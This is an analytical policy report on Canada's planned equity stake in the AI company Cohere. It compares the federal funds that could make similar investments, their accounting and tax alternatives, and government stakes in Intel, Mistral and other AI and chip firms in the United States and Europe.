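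The claim is strongest if it refers to companies whose main business is developing their own language models, ranked by valuation. Cohere's US$20.5 billion valuation is well above the €11.7 billion (about US$14 billion) at which investors valued Mistral in September 2025. But Mistral's valuation was more than a year old when Gomez spoke, and Cohere's had roughly tripled in the same period.

The claim is weaker when measured by revenue. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Mistral's sales were running at more than US$400 million a year. Cohere ended 2025 at US$240 million and, on the estimate above, did not pass US$400 million until around the third quarter of 2026. Mistral was probably still the larger business when Gomez made his claim, unless it had stopped growing since February.

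## The federal funds that could repeat the deal

Champagne forecast a state "more involved" in strategic companies but did not say how it would pay for its investments. To buy shares, a government needs a legal body to hold them and money that Parliament has approved. By late 2026, Ottawa had both in place for clean energy and mining. For AI, it had CDEV, which negotiated the Cohere deal, and two new funds that had not yet announced an investment.

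### From research grants to ownership

Federal AI policy began with research. The 2017 budget proposed $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes*. The money supported scientists and institutes, and the public got no shares in the companies those scientists later founded. By August 2025, Ottawa had announced more than $4.4 billion for AI and digital research infrastructure since 2016, the Government of Canada reported. More than half of that came from the 2024 budget, which emphasized computing power and adoption. The commitment to Cohere equals over a third of the $4.4 billion.

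Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada records that Cohere's $240 million computing subsidy came from the Strategic Response Fund, a general programme for industry. After signing the 2025 memorandum with Cohere, Solomon told reporters he wanted similar agreements with other "strategically important" companies so that departments could buy from them faster, according to BetaKit's *The feds are picking Canadian tech winners through MOUs*. Leaders of Dominion Dynamics, a Canadian defence startup, complained to BetaKit that the government had "anointed" Cohere.

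The June 2026 AI strategy added ownership to these tools. It also set a target for 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12% in 2025, Bloomberg Government reported. Buying shares does little to meet that target, since a company counts towards it whether it adopts an American model or Cohere's.

In late October, right after the Cohere announcement, Solomon told BetaKit that this would not be the last time Ottawa took a stake in a Canadian technology company. Riehl treats Champagne's remarks a few days later as an echo of that interview, but Solomon promised more stakes, whereas Champagne only expected them. Solomon did not name a company, an amount or a date, and he does not control the main body that could carry out his promise.

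### CDEV and the Canada Growth Fund

The government set up CDEV in 1982, and it answers to Parliament through the finance minister. Its mandate is to commercially manage the holdings the government assigns to it, and to sell them when the government wants to. The mandate isn't limited to a particular industry, and CDEV's assets have included a pipeline and a share of an oil field. This is presumably why Ottawa could use it for Cohere without waiting for Parliament to create a new fund.

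However, CDEV has no standing fund for AI companies. A venture fund with $1 billion chooses among candidates, whereas CDEV mostly takes on what the government assigns it, and ministers have to find the money each time. CDEV can negotiate the price, but another stake on the Cohere model would start with another political decision about which company to back.

CDEV's subsidiary, the Canada Growth Fund, works more like an ordinary investor. It has $15 billion, according to The Star's *Canada offers Teck US$282mil for strategic metals growth* (2026), and a subsidiary of PSP Investments manages its portfolio. PSP also invests pension money, so it and the Growth Fund could both own parts of the same company. PSP Investments' *Disclosure Teck Resources* describes a conflict-of-interest policy that requires them to disclose such overlaps. PSP already owns Cohere shares, but the Growth Fund is unlikely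 to buy any, because its purpose is to finance clean technology and related industries such as critical minerals.

In February 2026 the Growth Fund committed up to US$85 million to a group that is buying a nickel mine in Thompson, Manitoba. Its partners include the mine's current owner, Vale Base Metals, and together they plan to invest US$200 million in the business. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Government welcomes Canada Growth Fund investment in Thompson Nickel Mine* (2026), the deal needs regulatory approval and is expected to close at the end of 2026. The document's opening terms include no job target. Champagne welcomed this investment eight months before he praised the one in Cohere.

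### The Teck investment

In July 2026 the government announced that it would put up to $400 million into Teck Resources, a Canadian mining company. The natural resources minister, Tim Hodgson, said there was no tradable equity to buy, so Ottawa would instead tie the value of its investment to the output of Teck's metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia, according to Miningmx's *Canada mulls C$400m Teck metals investment*.

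Teck plans to spend up to $850 million on expanding the smelter, so the federal money could cover nearly half the cost. BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa to invest up to $400 million in Teck critical minerals smelter* (2026) reports that the expansion could double Teck's production of germanium and antimony and add gallium. Manufacturers need germanium for fibre optics and gallium for radar and some semiconductors.

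The Canada Growth Fund would make what the government calls an "equity-like investment". The Canada Critical Minerals Accelerator, a programme that Export Development Canada runs for the natural resources department, also signed the agreement, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada announces first agreement under new Canada Critical Minerals Accelerator* (2026). Like the AI strategy, the accelerator moves away from grants. It lets Ottawa invest alongside companies and put the returns into later projects, according to Canadian Government Executive.

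The July agreement sets only the framework for the investment and opens talks on offtake rights, which would entitle Canada to buy some of the smelter's metal. These rights would be useful in a shortage even if the investment lost money, and an ordinary shareholder would not get them. A comparable right in an AI deal might be reserved computing capacity, or a permanent licence to use and modify the company's models if a foreign buyer took it over.

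As of early December, the government does not appear to have completed the Teck investment or announced a stake in another AI company.

### The Canadian Tech Growth Fund

The Canadian Tech Growth Fund is the only one of these funds that the government designed for technology companies. The June strategy gave it $500 million. According to a version of the strategy that Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) obtained, the fund should "close the scaleup capital gap", meaning the shortage of money for companies that have a working product and need to grow quickly. Tolomia (2026) lists keeping talent, intellectual property and ownership in Canada among the fund's aims.

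The fund may buy shares but does not have to. Tolomia describes "flexible investment support", which could also include loans or debt that later converts into shares. The government does not appear to have announced who will choose the companies, what return the fund should earn or how large a stake it may take.

The Tech Growth Fund is too small to make another investment the size of the Cohere deal. If it invested $25 million at a time, it could back 20 companies, or ten if it kept half its money for later rounds, as venture investors often do. Investing $25 million in a company worth $200 million after the round would give it 12.5%. That is almost three times the percentage Ottawa may get in Cohere, for one sixty-fourth of the money. The fund could therefore have more influence over its companies than Ottawa has over Cohere. But more of them would probably fail, and ministers would have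 to accept a run of small public losses while they waited for one large gain.

### The Canada Strong Fund

Carney announced a sovereign wealth fund, the Canada Strong Fund, on 27 April 2026 as part of the spring economic update. A source told the *Globe and Mail* that Ottawa would use the fund for larger investments in emerging "national champions" and leave smaller AI stakes to the Tech Growth Fund, according to The Deep Dive's *Carney Government’s National AI Strategy to Launch Startup Fund, Equity Stakes*.

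The official description gives AI much less prominence. The Government of Canada's *Canada Strong Fund* (2026) mentions infrastructure, advanced manufacturing, energy and mining. The Deep Dive's *Canada To Invest $25 Billion In Canada Strong Fund Over 3 Years* reports that the fund will probably look first at projects going through the Major Projects Office, the federal body that guides large construction projects through approvals, and at firms that other federal programmes support. The second group could include AI companies. In the spring, Senator Colin Deacon and Liam Gill, who runs a capital programme at the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, said they hoped the fund would invest in growing companies, according to BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*.

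The government plans to give the fund $25 billion over three years. That would pay for about 15 investments the size of the one in Cohere, but a careful manager would not concentrate the money in so few companies. If the fund limited each holding to 5% of its starting capital, the largest could be $1.25 billion, which is less than the investment in Cohere.

A new Crown corporation with its own chief executive and an independent board will run the fund. It will mostly buy minority stakes and may use ordinary shares, preferred shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, noted that the government had yet to introduce the legislation to create it. In early November, Riehl still described the fund as something Ottawa had "teed up".

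Champagne's forecast is hard to reconcile with the board's independence, because a finance minister cannot promise that the fund will back any particular champion if its directors choose investments for their returns. The cabinet can give a Crown corporation a formal directive, which it must table in Parliament, but using one to force an investment would undercut the claim that the fund is commercial. The fund's mandate to earn "market-rate returns" is also hard to reconcile with Solomon's aim of keeping companies in Canada. If the fund accepted a lower price from a Canadian buyer to prevent a foreign takeover, it would give up some of its return.

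Ottawa could still use the Strong Fund to hold the government's Cohere shares. Under the fund's official description, the government can contribute assets other than cash, so CDEV could transfer its Cohere shares once the fund exists. Cohere would get no new money, but a professional board would decide how to vote the shares and when to sell them. The government has not announced such a plan.

#### A wealth fund without a surplus

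Most sovereign wealth funds invest surplus government revenue. Norway's, worth about US$2 trillion, receives revenue from oil and gas, and Alberta set up its Heritage fund in 1976 to invest fossil-fuel royalties. The Logic contrasts these with the Canada Strong Fund, which is to grow through its own returns and "asset recycling", or selling one public asset to buy another. The fund will invest only in Canada, at least at first, so a Canadian recession would hurt both it and the federal budget at the same time.

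Canada has no surplus to invest. The November budget projects a deficit of $62.3 billion for 2026–27 and more than $50 billion in each of the following four years, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026), so Ottawa will in effect borrow the $25 billion. At an interest rate of, say, 3.5%, that would cost $875 million a year, and the fund would make Canadians richer only if it earned more than that.

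The government also wants to let Canadians invest their savings in the fund, with a share of any gains and protection for the money they put in. If a saver invests $1,000 and the assets behind it fall to $800, the government or the fund has to cover the missing $200. Taxpayers, including those with no savings to invest, would probably bear the main risk for these savers.

### Venture capital and the bank merger

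Since 2013 Ottawa has also supported startups by investing through BDC in private venture funds, whose managers choose the companies. The 2025 budget promised another $1 billion over three years for this approach through the Venture and Growth Capital Catalyst Initiative, and a further $750 million for early growth-stage companies.

Suppose Ottawa puts $100 million into a fund that raises another $200 million from pension plans and banks. The manager can then invest $300 million, less fees, and all the investors lose money if the manager chooses badly. Ministers don't have a chosen company to promote or a promise about its headquarters to enforce. To attract private investors, the government has sometimes accepted a smaller share of the profits than theirs, so taxpayers earn less when a fund does well.

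The November budget also includes plans to merge BDC and Export Development Canada, the two largest federal lenders to business, into one Crown corporation, according to *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026). The idea follows from the government's statement in the spring that it would review the mandates of all its financing bodies to avoid duplication. Both lenders have invested in Cohere, for example, in different years and at different prices.

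A merged bank could serve a company from its first loan to its first foreign contract, and founders would have one fewer agency to deal with. It could also give a single company more support, because the two lenders now have separate limits on what they will risk. But each institution operates under its own Act of Parliament, so the merger needs legislation. Large mergers also tend to occupy managers for a year or more, which could slow new investment just when Ottawa wants to increase it.

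### Why shares affect the deficit less than grants

Federal accounts treat a grant as an expense, so giving a company $1.6 billion raises the deficit by $1.6 billion. Buying $1.6 billion of shares at a fair price doesn't change the deficit, because the government exchanges cash for an asset of equal value. Ottawa has to borrow the same amount in both cases and pay the same interest, which does count towards the deficit.

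The table compares the two, again assuming interest of 3.5%.

| | Grant of $1.6 billion | Shares bought for $1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra borrowing | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Added to the deficit on payment | $1.6 billion | Nothing |
| Interest each year | $56 million | $56 million |
| Added to the deficit if the shares later lose half their value | Nothing | $800 million |
| Added if the company fails | Nothing | $1.6 billion |

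This is why the Canada Strong Fund's $25 billion is described as being "on a cash basis." Ottawa will pay out that amount, but the deficit will rise by much less unless the investments lose value.

Ottawa normally records a conditionally repayable contribution as an expense and counts repayments only once the conditions for them are met. Cohere's $240 million computing subsidy would therefore add more to the deficit at the start than the government's purchase of Cohere shares, even though the share purchase is nearly seven times as large.

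Losses on shares eventually reach the deficit, but the timing depends on who holds them. Under the accounting rules for Canadian governments, an owner usually records shares that have no market price at what it paid for them until they suffer a lasting loss. CDEV has used the international standards for commercial companies, which require it to estimate the value of the shares it owns each year. The government then includes a Crown corporation's results in its own. If CDEV holds the Cohere shares and accounts for them this way, a low price in Cohere's next financing round could affect federal accounts long before anyone sells the shares.

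The different treatment is reasonable, since a government that owns something valuable is better off than one that has given the money away. But it can also tempt ministers to support companies by buying shares. The budget promises to balance day-to-day spending with revenue by 2027–28, a year early, and to keep debt falling relative to the economy, and buying shares has almost no immediate effect on either target. If Ottawa paid $1.6 billion for shares worth $1 billion, the extra $600 million would be a subsidy. Accountants should record that part as an expense, but they could easily miss it because the true value of a private company is uncertain.

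### The tax route in the November budget

The budget's largest new measure for founders leaves the choice of companies to private investors. The Canada Growth Incentive would exempt up to $15 million of an entrepreneur's gains from selling a business. Investors who sell shares in one Canadian small business can currently defer the tax if they buy into another by the end of the next calendar year, and the incentive would extend that deadline to as much as five years in some cases. The government estimates the cost at $715 million over five years, McIntyre reports.

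Canada taxes half of a capital gain, and the top federal rate is 33%, so a full exemption would save a founder about $2.5 million in federal tax (15 × 0.5 × 0.33). The whole $715 million would cover fewer than 300 such founders even if the longer deferral cost nothing.

Investor groups had asked for something like this. *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that they wanted a Canadian version of an American tax break for shares in small companies, as well as a deferral for people who reinvest. Claudio Rojas, head of the National Angel Capital Organization, an association of early-stage investors, told McIntyre that "capital flows to where the after-tax returns justify the risk".

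A tax break avoids the conflicts of interest of a federal stake, and its largest benefits go to people whose companies attracted buyers. But Ottawa gets no shares, and some of the money will go to founders who would have started their companies anyway. The exemption also rewards selling, so unless the final rules exclude foreign buyers, it could give the founders of a company like Taalas another reason to accept an American offer, which Solomon says he wants to prevent. The deferral fits his aim better because it applies only to money that stays in Canadian companies.

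Ottawa is putting more than twice as much money into Cohere as it would give up through the tax incentive. But lost tax revenue adds to the deficit as it occurs, so over five years the incentive would increase the deficit more than the Cohere purchase would, unless Cohere loses a large part of its value.

### What Ottawa can use now

A federal budget sets out plans, but Parliament has to approve the spending and pass any new laws. The table shows how far each instrument appears to have progressed by early December 2026.

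| Instrument | Legal status | Money | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEV | In operation | Up to $1.6 billion committed to Cohere | Cohere, with no confirmed payment |
| Canada Growth Fund | In operation | $15 billion | Several, with Teck and the Thompson mine still to close |
| BDC and Export Development Canada | In operation, with a merger proposed | Their own capital | Both have bought Cohere shares |
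| New venture capital money | Promised in the 2025 budget, partly through BDC | $1.75 billion | Private managers are to choose most of them |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | Announced in June 2026 | $500 million promised | None announced |
| Canada Strong Fund | Needs its own legislation | $25 billion promised over three years | None announced |
| Canada Growth Incentive | Proposed in November 2026, needs changes to tax law | $715 million estimated cost | Private investors choose |

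If Solomon wanted to buy into another large AI company before the end of the year, he would almost certainly have to go through CDEV again, and Champagne would have to find the money. BDC could make a smaller investment on its own authority.

The government has also not narrowed down which companies it might choose. Its recent national security strategy lists frontier AI as a priority alongside critical minerals, defence, energy, transportation, pharmaceuticals, biotechnology, food security and financial systems. A policy insider complained to BetaKit before the budget that "everything's a priority, so nothing's a priority". Almost any large Canadian company could claim to fit one of these priorities, and those with the best access to ministers would be well placed to do so first.

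## Government stakes in AI and chip companies in the United States and Europe

The American government owns shares in Intel, a chipmaker, worth many times Canada's commitment to Cohere, but it does not appear to own part of any leading developer of AI models. European governments have bought stakes in model developers, usually for much smaller sums.

### How Intel's grants became shares

On 22 August 2025 Intel, which designs processors and makes them in its own factories, agreed to give the American government shares in return for federal funding it had not yet received. The Department of Commerce had awarded Intel grants for new plants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States, to be paid as the work reached agreed milestones. The rest of the funding was to come from a related programme, Secure Enclave, which was to fund chips for the American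 military and intelligence agencies.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the American securities regulator, sets out the terms. The government would pay US$8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million ordinary shares, in two parts:

- US$5.695 billion in factory grants, paid early, for 274.6 million shares at US$20.74 each;
- US$3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, for 158.7 million shares at US$20 each, which stay in escrow until the government pays for them.

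The US government's 9.9% stake in Intel has an average price of US$20.47 a share, according to Intel (2025). In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aims were American "dominance in artificial intelligence" and stronger national security. President Donald Trump valued the shares that day at about US$11 billion, which means the government was getting them for roughly a fifth less than his valuation.

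The escrow clause also favours the government. If any of the Secure Enclave money goes unpaid, for whatever reason, the government still receives half of the matching shares for free and Intel cancels the other half. If the government had paid none of it, it would have received 79 million shares.

Intel had little room to refuse. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents, first reported by WIRED, that include Intel's notes of a call with David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could turn the offer down, but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The board's minutes record that directors found the economic terms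 unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

### The control Washington gained and gave up

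The US government has no seat on Intel's board and must normally vote its shares as the board recommends. It may vote freely on proposals that would breach its agreement with Intel, make it harder for Intel to comply with that agreement, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception is broad. It would surely cover a shareholder proposal to stop making chips for the military, and perhaps a merger with a foreign company.

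The warrants give the government more influence over whether Intel keeps control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies as well as Intel. They entitle the government to buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at US$20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of the foundry falls below 51%. The foundry is the part of Intel that the government most wants to keep American-owned. The warrants expire in August 2030.

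These warrants are a working example of a penalty in shares, one of the tools Ottawa could have used with Cohere. At Intel's closing price of US$56.28 on 6 November 2026, the government could have used them to buy US$13.5 billion of shares for US$4.8 billion. The US$8.7 billion difference would have come from Intel's other shareholders. The penalty grows as Intel's shares rise, but Intel can still sell the foundry if a buyer offers enough to cover the cost. For Cohere, the trigger could be moving the headquarters or most of the research staff out of Canada.

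In return for the equity, the Commerce Department gave up its control over what Intel builds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Semiconductors* (2026) that the department had revised the award to remove every milestone Intel had not yet reached on its six projects. Each project would count as complete once Intel had spent as much on eligible costs as the award was worth. Intel had already spent that much, so the department declared all six complete. Intel no longer has to report progress on the removed milestones.

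Other recipients still face the original kind of conditions. A CHIPS Act award usually sets a due date for each milestone, and a company that misses the date loses the attached payment. The award also sets a "clawback date" for the whole project, after which the department may demand its money back. By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates. This evidence is early, since most of the remaining 125 milestones were not yet due, and the companies had agreed to the dates themselves. But the system shows that a government can publish how it enforces milestones without deterring companies.

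### What the Intel stake is worth

The holding's value has swung widely. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the prices on 22 June and 6 November, and GAO gives the July price.

| Date | Price per share | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (price in the agreement) | US$20.47 | US$8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | US$140.94 | US$61 billion |
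| 15 July 2026 | US$102.99 | US$44.6 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | US$56.28 | US$24.4 billion |

The government therefore still had a paper gain of about US$15.5 billion in early November. About US$8.9 billion of the US$24.4 billion is in the shares that were initially held in escrow, which the government receives only as it pays the Secure Enclave money.

On 2 July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". Even at the June record, the government's gain on its Intel stake was about US$52 billion. It could not have collected that gain because the agreement barred the Commerce Department from transferring any shares for a year, and the ban ended two months after the peak. The department may now sell only through offerings spread among many investors, and selling a tenth of Intel would probably push the price down.

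The profit does not show that state ownership made Intel a better company. Phillips notes that shares in the chip companies Arm and Marvell also hit records in June, then fell by 60% and 55%. Intel's data centre revenue rose 78% in its most recent quarter, but demand for AI chips explains that at least as well as Washington's stake does. The stake may have reassured customers that the government would not let Intel fail. If so, part of the gain comes from an implied promise that could cost taxpayers a lot in a bad year.

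Intel's filing also warned that foreign governments might restrict a company partly owned by the US government. Sales outside the United States made up 76% of Intel's revenue in 2024. Cohere, too, exports heavily and sells to foreign governments. A German customer may worry less about a Canadian government stake than an American one, but a customer that chose Cohere to escape one government's influence might still worry about what another could do with its shares.

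### Later American stakes

The Commerce Department has since made equity a regular part of its awards. NIST (2026), the agency in the department that runs the programme, issued funding terms in April under which applicants may have to hand over shares, warrants, royalties or intellectual property licences. The table lists the later deals that GAO describes and seven that the department announced at the end of July.

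| Recipient | Business | Federal funding | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | AI that searches for new materials | US$500 million | Signed |
| I-Pulse | Chips for harsh environments | US$250 million | Signed |
| xLight | Light sources for printing chips | US$150 million | Signed |
| USA Rare Earth | Mining and magnets | US$277 million and a US$1.3 billion loan | Signed |
| Crucible Metals | Metal refining | US$210 million | Signed |
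| Vulcan Elements | Magnets | US$50 million | Signed |
| Nine quantum computing projects | Quantum computers | About US$2 billion | Preliminary |
| Seven chip-technology companies | Memory, packaging, optics and others | Up to US$874 million | Letters of intent |

GAO gives the value of the equity for only one company in the table, USA Rare Earth. The company provided shares worth US$277 million, equal to its grant, and warrants worth about US$302 million in connection with its loan. GAO treats the terms of the other signed deals as proprietary, so American taxpayers know about as little about them as Canadians know about the Cohere contract.

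SandboxAQ comes closest to being an AI developer. It combines physics and chemistry simulations with AI to screen millions of candidate materials. It will use the award to look for replacements for toxic chemicals, rare-earth magnets and imported battery minerals. The Department of Commerce calls its holding a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" but does not give a percentage. SandboxAQ does not compete with Cohere or OpenAI in general language models.

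The seven July companies all work on hardware. GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, could receive up to US$300 million to put optical connections next to AI processors, and Kepler could receive up to US$245 million for a new type of AI memory. The Department of Commerce would take a minority stake in each, but it still has to complete its checks before making final awards.

Some of this money was meant for shared research. Congress provided US$11 billion for chip research and development, and the department cancelled US$7.8 billion of awards from it. By far the largest would have paid a non-profit organisation, Natcast, to run a national centre where companies and universities could share expensive equipment. The department said that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. It then used money from the same US$11 billion for the SandboxAQ, I-Pulse and xLight awards.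 GAO found that the public information on these deals did not show how they fit the programmes that Congress had required. Shares in one company may return money to the government, but a shared laboratory can help hundreds of companies, including some that officials would not have chosen to fund.

### Proposals for public ownership of the leading AI labs

In June 2026, politicians aligned with both parties began discussing public ownership of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Trump told reporters that Americans could become partners in the AI revolution and said, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He planned to meet AI companies about the idea, but no legal mechanism for it existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

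Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The shares would carry votes, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation, and the commission could use the votes to block decisions that harm the public. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

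Under the bill's assumptions, a US$7 trillion fund would pay out 5% a year, or US$350 billion, which is a little over US$1,000 for each American. But OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable (Fortune, 2026), so the fund could not count on dividends from them and might have to sell shares to make the payments. Sanders answered that the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The public would pay nothing upfront, which is the clearest difference from Canada's purchase. If share prices fell, though, the fund would lose value, and the payments people had come to rely on could shrink.

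Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated having each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described the talks as early and linked them to rising political pressure. At a valuation of US$850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth US$42.5 billion. Ottawa is paying $1.6 billion for about the same percentage of Cohere.

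Neither plan is a national champions policy. If every large lab gives up the same share, the government does not have to choose among them and has no financial reason to favour one over another. It would still have a reason to regulate all of them lightly. Giving the government a 5% stake might be a good bargain for companies that hope to avoid a 50% tax or strict safety rules.

### Bpifrance and Mistral

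France supports Mistral, a Paris developer of language models, through Bpifrance, a public investment bank. Bpifrance lends to French companies and buys shares in them, with the stated aim of helping them grow while earning a return. It joined Mistral's first financing round in June 2023, when the company was a few weeks old, and invested again in later rounds.

Bpifrance does not appear to have published the size of its holding in Mistral, but it probably bought well under 1% of the company in the September 2025 round. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in that round at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, invested €1.3 billion and came to own about 11%. Bpifrance and six other investors together supplied the remaining €400 million, which bought 3.4% of the company.

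Its earlier shares have gained far more. For illustration, €5 million invested in the first round, which valued Mistral at about €240 million, would have bought 2.1% of the company. Later rounds would have diluted this to roughly 1.3%, worth about €150 million at the September 2025 price, or 30 times the original sum. A government that waits until a company is worth $35.7 billion cannot expect a return like that, though most of the startups a public bank backs this early will return little or nothing.

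Most of the French state's help for Mistral, such as loans and contracts, does not increase the state's stake in the company. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and related research bodies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Bpifrance was among the lenders for the company's data centre near Paris and is a partner, with Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, in a plan for a much larger AI campus outside the city. Mistral also trained its first model partly on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the European Union helped pay for.

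France can be a more assertive owner where it sees a direct military interest. In 2025 it agreed to pay up to €410 million for full ownership of the struggling technology company Atos's supercomputer business, whose machines help simulate French nuclear weapons. France supports Mistral too, but apparently doesn't consider it important enough to control.

Bpifrance also holds half of a joint 27.5% French and Italian stake in the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. The two governments have equal rights in the company. In 2025, Italy's economy minister publicly withdrew his support for the chief executive after the supervisory board rejected an Italian nominee, while France continued to back him. Canada and Germany could have a similar dispute over where Cohere puts its research jobs, although they do not share a holding in the company in this way.

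### Britain's Sovereign AI unit

The United Kingdom has given its Sovereign AI unit up to £500 million (roughly $900 million) to help AI companies start and stay in Britain. The unit is part of the government but is supposed to work at the speed of a venture fund. Its chair is James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. The unit can buy shares in companies and give them time on public supercomputers.

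The unit announced its first equity investments in April 2026. They included Callosum, a startup whose software lets different kinds of AI chips work together, and Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab that David Silver founded after leading research on game-playing AI at Google DeepMind. Ineffable raised US$1.1 billion at a valuation of US$5.1 billion, mostly from American venture capital firms and technology companies. Both investments are too recent to judge, and the government does not appear to have published what percentage it owns of either company or whether it can veto a sale.

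Ottawa's commitment to Cohere alone is far larger than the British unit's whole budget, part of which goes to computing and research. Britain can therefore absorb several failed investments. But Ineffable could raise more than a billion US dollars in its first round without much public money, so there is the same doubt about the additionality of the British stake as of the Canadian one. Supercomputer time probably makes more difference to a startup with ten employees, because renting enough chips on the open market can take months and a small company has little bargaining power.

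### Germany and the European Union

The German federal government does not appear to have bought shares in Aleph Alpha. In November 2023 the company announced more than US$500 million in new funding at a press conference attended by the economy minister, Robert Habeck. The lead investors were Schwarz, the engineering company Bosch and Ipai, an AI park in Heilbronn that the state of Baden-Württemberg helps fund. The German press later reported that only about €110 million was equity and that most of the rest was research money from a foundation tied to Schwarz's owner. Public bodies supported the company mainly as customers. Baden-Württemberg, for example, used Aleph Alpha's technology in an assistant for civil servants.

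Germany is not relying on a single supplier either. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced plans to bring AI from Mistral and the German software company SAP into their public administrations. Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha will therefore not guarantee it German government contracts.

Spain has gone further than Germany. In 2025 a state-owned technology fund, SETT, invested €67.5 million in Multiverse Computing, a San Sebastián company that compresses AI models so they run on cheaper hardware. SETT provided more than a third of the €189 million round, a larger share than Ottawa will provide of Cohere's Series E if the company raises the full amount.

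The European Union can buy shares too, through the European Innovation Council Fund. The fund usually invests at most €10 million in a young company, though a newer scheme for strategic technologies allows up to €30 million, or about $50 million. Ottawa is committing about 32 times that higher limit to Cohere. The EU mostly makes larger investments through private managers. The European Tech Champions Initiative, which several member states and the European Investment Bank finance, invests in big venture funds that choose the companies. The European Commission has also planned a Scaleup Europe Fund of around €5 billion, with private investors and a private manager.

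EU law helps to explain why European stakes are small. Member states generally need the Commission's approval before they subsidise a company in a way that distorts competition. Buying shares does not count as a subsidy if a private investor would have accepted the same terms, and a government can show this most easily by investing alongside private investors who put in substantial sums at the same price. A government supplying a quarter of a very large round would face closer scrutiny. Canada has no equivalent authority to check Ottawa's claim that it invested in Cohere on a "commercial basis".

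### Old grants and new cash

The US government obtained its Intel shares with money it had already promised, while the Canadian government is committing new money. The American method looks much cheaper for taxpayers, because the government would have paid Intel the US$8.9 billion anyway if the company had met the conditions. It is worse for the company, because Intel gave up a tenth of its equity for no more than it had been due, though it got the factory money sooner and no longer risked losing it by missing a milestone. Cohere will receive up to $1.6 billion in new funding.

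The American method also requires a grant to convert into shares and a company that cannot easily refuse. A government can do this once with little warning, but after that companies will treat every grant as a possible claim on their shares. Intel said in its filing that other governments might try to convert their own grants to the company. If Ottawa had made such a demand of Cohere, it would have undercut Solomon's effort to give AI companies reasons to stay in Canada.

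Canada could have combined the two approaches more openly by asking for shares in return for its $240 million computing subsidy, the kind of exchange USA Rare Earth accepted. Investors valued Cohere at US$5.5 billion (about $7.7 billion) in July 2024, five months before Ottawa awarded the subsidy. At that price, Ottawa would have received about 3% of the company. Later rounds, including a full Series E, would have diluted that to around 2.2%, worth nearly $800 million at the October 2026 price. Cohere's shareholders might have objected, but they would have known the terms before accepting the money.

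The conditions attached to a government stake matter as much as its price. Washington dropped Intel's construction milestones when it took equity in the company, whereas Ottawa says it will both own shares in Cohere and hold it to promises on jobs and computing. If the Canadian contract lets Ottawa refuse a payment, it combines the shares in the Intel deal with the milestones of an ordinary CHIPS Act grant. Otherwise, Ottawa has paid cash for a position much like Washington's, but without the warrants.

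The United States can also share in companies' profits without owning a stake. Of the 40 CHIPS Act projects that the Commerce Department had funded by July 2025, 27 came with "upside-sharing" agreements, under which a company pays the government part of any profit above a set level. According to GAO, the department did not expect to collect much. It wanted to stop companies from understating their likely profits to get bigger grants. Ottawa could add a similar clause to its next computing subsidy, which would give it a claim on some of a company's profits without a vote in the company's decisions.

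### A development bank or a direct stake

Canada had already taken the French approach with Cohere in 2025, when BDC bought shares as one investor among many, much as Bpifrance did with Mistral. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. The October commitment is a different kind of policy because of its size and the prime minister's role in announcing it.

Bpifrance could decide at each Mistral funding round whether to buy more shares, based on new information about the company and a new price that other investors had accepted. If Mistral had performed poorly in 2024, the bank could have stopped investing without breaking a promise or embarrassing a minister. Ottawa could stop only by refusing a staged payment, if its contract allows that, and the refusal would attract heavy press coverage.

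A public bank also spreads its risk. The loss of a small stake in Mistral would be one entry among thousands in Bpifrance's accounts.

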